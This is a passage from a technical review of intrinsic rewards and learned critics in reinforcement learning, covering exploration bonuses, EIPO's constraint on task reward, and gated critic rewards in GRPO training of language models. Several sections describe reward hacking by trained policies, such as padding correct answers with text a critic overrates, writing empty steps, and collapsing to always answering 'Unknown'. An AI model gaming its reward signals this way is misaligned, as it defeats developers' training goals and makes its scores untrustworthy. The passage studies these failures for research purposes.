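The team also tested exploration bonuses on a standard set of five games, four of which are easy to explore. One of the pseudo-counts did worse than ε-greedy exploration in every game except Seaquest. Random network distillation and curiosity matched ε-greedy but never beat it.

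Poor tuning does not explain these results. Researchers usually tune bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge, so the team retuned two of them on five other games. Scores rose in those five but not in other easy games. However, an earlier version of the study, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2019), notes that its random network distillation used the original method's bonus formula but not its other techniques. The complete method might do better.

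### Changed behavior in grid mazes

A bonus can also change how an agent behaves without changing its score much. Villalobos-Arias, Forbes and colleagues (2025), in *Minding Motivation*, measured this in five small grid mazes. They mostly chose mazes that an agent can learn without a bonus, so that they had normal behavior to compare with. The bonuses were based on visit counts, Pathak's curiosity and the randomness of the policy's choices. The team also tested a corrected form of each bonus that, like potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policies unchanged.

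Each trained agent's divergence from the agent without a bonus is the sum, over all squares, of the absolute differences in the share of time the two agents spent there. It is 0 if they divide their time identically and 2 if they never visit the same squares. A value of 0.4 means that a fifth of the agent's time went to different squares.

| Bonus | Small locked room | Empty room | Four rooms | Two doors |
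|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Policy randomness | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| Visit counts, corrected | 0.37 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Policy randomness, corrected | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| Curiosity, corrected | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.63 |

In the four-room maze, five of the six bonuses lowered the average task reward. The agents kept searching inside rooms when they should have moved on, and the researchers think the bonus distracted them.

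Behavior that differed from the baseline's was not always worse. In the small locked room, two of the ten agents without a bonus never learned the task, while the agents with visit counts learned it reliably. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues judged many of the policies trained with a bonus to be closer to the ideal route than the baseline was. The table does not compare the baseline agents with one another, so part of the divergence may be ordinary variation between runs.

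The corrected bonuses changed behavior about as much as the ordinary ones. The average divergence in the table is 0.60 with the correction and 0.59 without it. This does not contradict the proof, because the agents had only limited training.

### A constraint on the task reward

*Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduces Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), a method that enforces the priority of the task reward. The agent may pursue the bonus only as long as doing so does not reduce the task reward it earns.

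Let J(π) be the expected task return of a policy π, B(π) its expected return from the bonus, and J* the highest task return that any policy can achieve. The problem is then to

maximize J(π) + B(π), subject to J(π) = J*

A standard way to handle such a constraint is to put a price α ≥ 0 on breaking it. The result is called the Lagrangian:

L = J(π) + B(π) + α · (J(π) − J*)

The term in brackets is zero if the policy meets the constraint and negative if it falls short. Collecting the terms that contain J(π) gives

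L = (1 + α) · J(π) + B(π) − α · J*

The last term is the same for every policy, so for a given α the agent trains on an ordinary weighted sum in which the task reward counts 1 + α times as much as the bonus.

The remaining step is to find the right price. The agent chooses π to make L as large as possible, and the algorithm adjusts α to make L as small as possible. When α rises by a small amount, L changes by J(π) − J* times that amount. Moving α in the direction that lowers L gives the rule

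α ← α − β · (J(π) − J*)

where β is a step size. If the policy falls short of J*, the price goes up.

Suppose one route through a game earns 10 in task reward and no bonus, while another earns 8 in task reward and a bonus of 5. With α = 1, the routes are worth 20 and 21 (leaving out the last term), so the agent prefers the one with the bonus. Its shortfall in task reward is 2, so a step size of 0.5 raises α to 2. The routes are now worth 30 and 29, so the agent switches to the one with more task reward.

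In practice J* is unknown, so Chen and colleagues estimate it with a second policy that trains on the task reward alone. One policy plays while the other learns from the recorded play, and they swap roles when the objective stops improving.

Unlike a decay schedule, this rule responds to evidence of harm. It can also raise the bonus's weight again if the agent with the bonus earns more task reward than the agent without it. In a simple navigation task, α fell at first and then rose after the agent found the goal.

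### EIPO on Atari games

Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with random network distillation on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They report the probability of improvement, which is roughly the chance that one method outscores another on the same game. Ordinary random network distillation had a 0.49 probability of improvement over training on the task reward alone. These are about even odds, which agrees with the findings on Rainbow. EIPO's probability of improvement over the same baseline was 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.67).

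EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of beating a linearly decaying bonus. In most games α rose during training, which is consistent with a decay schedule, but in some it fell, including Carnival, where a late increase in exploration coincided with a jump in the score. On a smaller set of games, EIPO outperformed random network distillation even after the team tuned the bonus's weight separately for each game.

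The improvement depends on which bonus is used. The gains were less consistent with Pathak's curiosity than with random network distillation when α kept the same starting value and step size.

### Separate policies for exploring and exploiting

Developers can train two policies instead of constraining one. The first receives the bonus and explores to gather experience. The second, which the developer keeps, learns from that experience using only the task reward. The bonus can then affect which situations the second policy learns about, but not the objective it is trained on. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues cite the example of *Action Guidance*, which divides the task reward and the shaped reward between policies for a real-time strategy game.

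The second policy is hard to train because it learns from actions it might not have taken. Algorithms correct for this by weighting each action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. If the exploring policy takes an action 10% of the time and the second policy would take it 50% of the time, the action gets a weight of five. Over a sequence of ten such actions, the weights multiply to almost ten million, and a few lucky sequences dominate the training.

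Keeping the two policies similar avoids extreme weights but also restricts exploration. Chen and colleagues tested a decoupled method that does this with a KL penalty. Across all the games, it was no better than random network distillation with a normalized task reward. The table shows the games in which random network distillation beats training on the task reward alone. A score of 1 matches that of an agent trained with PPO on the task reward.

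| Method | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Random network distillation | 385 | 86 to 757 |
| With normalized task reward | 427 | 87 to 852 |
| With decaying weight | 384 | 84 to 753 |
| Decoupled policies | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| EIPO | 436 | 109 to 875 |

The intervals are too wide to rank the other four methods, but the decoupled policies clearly lost most of the benefit of the bonus. A likely reason is that the penalty tied the exploring policy to one that had not yet found any reward. Chen and colleagues conclude that similarity between the two policies does not help by itself and that the constraint on the task reward accounts for much of EIPO's success.

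### Counting the critic only for correct answers

Language model training allows a simpler form of priority, because a rule can often check the answer. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, use this check as a gate. (They are a different group from the one behind SophiaVL-R1.) A critic scores the reasoning from 0 to 1, but its score counts only if the resulting program passes every test:

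R = (format reward) + (outcome reward) + (outcome reward) · (critic's score)

The outcome reward is 1 if all tests pass and 0 otherwise, so a wrong answer earns nothing from the critic.

Suppose four answers all have the correct format, and the critic gives its highest score to a wrong one. The table leaves out the format reward, since it is the same for every answer.

| Answer | Passes all tests | Critic's score | Reward without gate | Advantage without gate | Reward with gate | Advantage with gate |
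|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.40 | 1.40 | +0.97 | 1.40 | +1.15 |
| B | Yes | 0.20 | 1.20 | +0.58 | 1.20 | +0.84 |
| C | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | +0.10 | 0 | −0.99 |
| D | No | 0.05 | 0.05 | −1.65 | 0 | −0.99 |

Both versions rank the correct answers first, but without the gate, wrong answer C still scores above the group's average, so training makes it slightly more likely. With the gate, training discourages both wrong answers equally, and the critic's score only affects which correct answer training favors.

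The gate also produces a training signal when every answer in a group is correct, whereas outcome-only GRPO produces none. But normalization can then magnify the critic's noise. A policy can also still exploit the critic by padding correct answers with text that the critic overrates.

### Results with the gate

The policy was Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, and the critic also had 7 billion parameters. Fan and colleagues trained the critic on pairs of reasoning texts. They made the pairs by having another model improve or deliberately damage an original, for example by adding factual errors or removing logical connections. They used no KL penalty, so the gate was the main protection against reward hacking.

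| Benchmark | Before training | Outcome only | With gated critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 88.4% | 85.9% | 86.6% |
| MBPP | 83.5% | 86.7% | 87.0% |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 56.1% | 58.5% | 68.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 3.8% | 15.1% | 20.8% |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 6.9% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| BigCodeBench, hard | 18.2% | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Average of all nine scores | 50.4% | 54.9% | 57.4% |

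More than four-fifths of the critic's contribution comes from three of the nine scores, those for the easy and medium parts of LiveCodeBench and the hard part of BigCodeBench. In mathematics, the gated critic raised the average score across three benchmarks from 48.0% to 51.5%. Accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at 83.0%, and the gain on AIME 2024 was two problems.

These gains are notable because the critic was not very accurate. It picked the better reasoning 58% of the time on a benchmark of 187 pairs that the team built from programming problems, where guessing would give 50%. It did much better on an existing benchmark, scoring 89% on code and nearly 100% on mathematics. The critic may have helped mainly when differences were easier to see than in the 187 pairs.

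Fan and colleagues tested the strict gate by replacing it with a gradual one that multiplied the critic's score by the share of tests passed. A program that passed nine out of ten tests earned 90% of its critic score. Over the first 500 training steps, training with the gradual gate gave consistently worse results on LiveCodeBench than training with the strict one. The team attributes the difference to exploitation of the critic's scores for incorrect programs.

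### Limiting the critic without a gate

A small maximum score for the critic has a similar effect on the ranking. *BoT-GRPO* (2026) combines a score for the whole answer with scores for its parts. Under its guidelines, rewards should be bounded and track task success, and the score for the whole answer should dominate. In the example with four answers, reducing the critic's weight to 0.3 would change the advantage of answer C from +0.10 to −0.70. But as with annealing, this protection disappears in groups where every answer is wrong.

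Another option is to use the outcome to determine whether training encourages or discourages an attempt, and use the critic only to weight the update at each step. If an attempt has an advantage of +1, one step might receive the full +1 and another +0.2. As long as the weights are never negative, the critic can't turn a failed attempt into a rewarded one.

*Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026) applies step scores in this way to an agent that repairs programs. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint and used the same per-attempt reward, but only one used step scores. The share of repairs that compiled and were semantically correct was 53.0% with step scores and 48.0% without. The attempts also became shorter, whereas they grew longer in the padding experiments.

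### What a KL penalty protects

A KL penalty also limits the damage a critic can do. It keeps the policy close to the reference model, whether or not this helps with the task, so it is most useful against strange text that the reference model would almost never write.

It gives much less protection against bad answers that are short or look ordinary. In the earlier example, a critic overrated by 0.6 a worthless kind of answer that the reference model wrote once in 1,000 attempts. Raising the share of these answers to a half requires a KL divergence of at least

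0.5 · ln(0.5/0.001) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.999) ≈ 2.8

With a coefficient of 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath, and the penalty subtracted from the reward, the change incurs a penalty of 0.11 but raises the policy's average reward by 0.30, so exploiting the critic still yields a net gain. Even if such answers initially had a probability of one in a million, the penalty would be only 0.25.

Monitoring the divergence may not reveal the problem either, because a divergence of 2.8 spread over a 500-token answer averages less than 0.006 per token.

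The policy that learned to write empty steps did so despite a KL penalty. A stronger penalty would have restrained it more, but would also have slowed its learning of correct solutions that the reference model rarely writes. Gao, Pan and colleagues saw this drawback on the Countdown puzzle, where even a small penalty sharply lowered accuracy.

### Constraints for language model critics

EIPO's constraint would address this more directly, since it compares task performance instead of wording. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method could balance other kinds of added reward, because nothing in the derivation is specific to novelty. They tested it on Atari games and simulated robots. The studies of language model critics described so far control the critic with weights, schedules and gates, and none trains a second policy to measure how much the critic reduces task reward.

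Such a comparison would have detected the harm in the video-editing experiment. The agent with a fixed critic weight ended with a lower outcome score than the agent trained on the outcome alone, so the rule would have raised the penalty on the shortfall and reduced the critic's influence. The rule would not have required choosing a decay window in advance.

The obstacles are mostly practical. Training a second language model roughly doubles the compute required, and the comparison is noisy. If each policy solves about half of 500 test questions, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so a small drop in performance could go unnoticed for a long time.

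Full decoupling is harder for text than for games because the correction weights multiply over every token. If the two policies differ by only 1% in the probability of each token, always in the same direction, the weight of a 1,000-token answer reaches about 21,000. A milder form uses the critic to select training examples without adding its scores to the reward. Ye and colleagues did this with their process reward model and avoided the rapid loss of variety that its scores had caused.

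### When correct answers are rare

A gate turns off the critic on the problems where the policy most needs guidance. If a policy succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a problem, about 92% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and the gated critic contributes nothing in those groups.

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) shows how outcome-only training can fail badly in this situation. Its puzzles give the prices of dishes relative to one another and ask for one of the prices. Half of the puzzles lack a necessary fact, so their correct answer is "Unknown". Before training, the three models tested solved less than 1% of the answerable puzzles. After training with GRPO, all three answered "Unknown" every time.

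| Training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Imitating reference solutions | 53.7% | 17.8% | 66.5% |
| Easier puzzles first | 94.1% | 50.0% | 97.1% |
| Reference solution added to each group | 65.7% | 60.6% | 99.3% |

A gated critic would probably not have helped. On the answerable puzzles, it would have had almost no correct answers to score. On the unanswerable ones, it would have rewarded whichever reasons for giving up sounded best.

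The last row shows the team's own remedy, ANCHOR, which places a correct solution in every group as if the policy had written it. Wrong answers are then compared with a correct one, and the policy also learns directly from the solution. ANCHOR keeps the task reward in charge without a critic, but it requires a complete worked solution for each training problem.

Developers could also open the gate whenever a group contains no correct answer. The critic would then guide training on the hardest problems, but without any task reward to counteract it. The policies trained on AIME problems learned to exploit their critics under these same conditions.

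A critic also needs to be suited to the task. *The Imitation Game* (2026) compared several rewards for GRPO on varied reasoning problems. Two of them came from process reward models trained only on mathematics, which the paper notes makes their scores less meaningful on other kinds of problem. Even if a gate keeps an uninformative critic from rewarding wrong answers, the critic's scores remain uninformative.

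### When the check is unreliable

All these methods assume that the task reward deserves priority. Liu and colleagues point out in their survey of reward models that rule-based checks usually need a known answer or a precise specification, which many tasks lack. If another language model judges the outcome instead, it can make the same mistakes as the critic, and a gate then lets through the answers that both overrate.

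Even a fairly accurate judge becomes unreliable when correct answers are rare. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones. About 5% of the accepted answers are wrong if the policy is right half the time, but 83% are wrong if it is right 1% of the time. In the second case, the gated critic mostly chooses among wrong answers that the judge accepted.

Rules can fail in the same way, as the oracle check in NetHack did. Fan and colleagues give a smaller example from programming. The model trained only on outcomes wrote a function to recognize perfect squares without considering negative numbers. The function passed the benchmark's basic tests and failed only a more thorough set. The critic scored the model's reasoning at 0.02, compared with 0.21 for a solution that handled negative numbers. Here the critic's scores reflected a difference that the basic tests missed, but under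 the gate, the faulty program would still have earned the full outcome reward if training had used only those tests.
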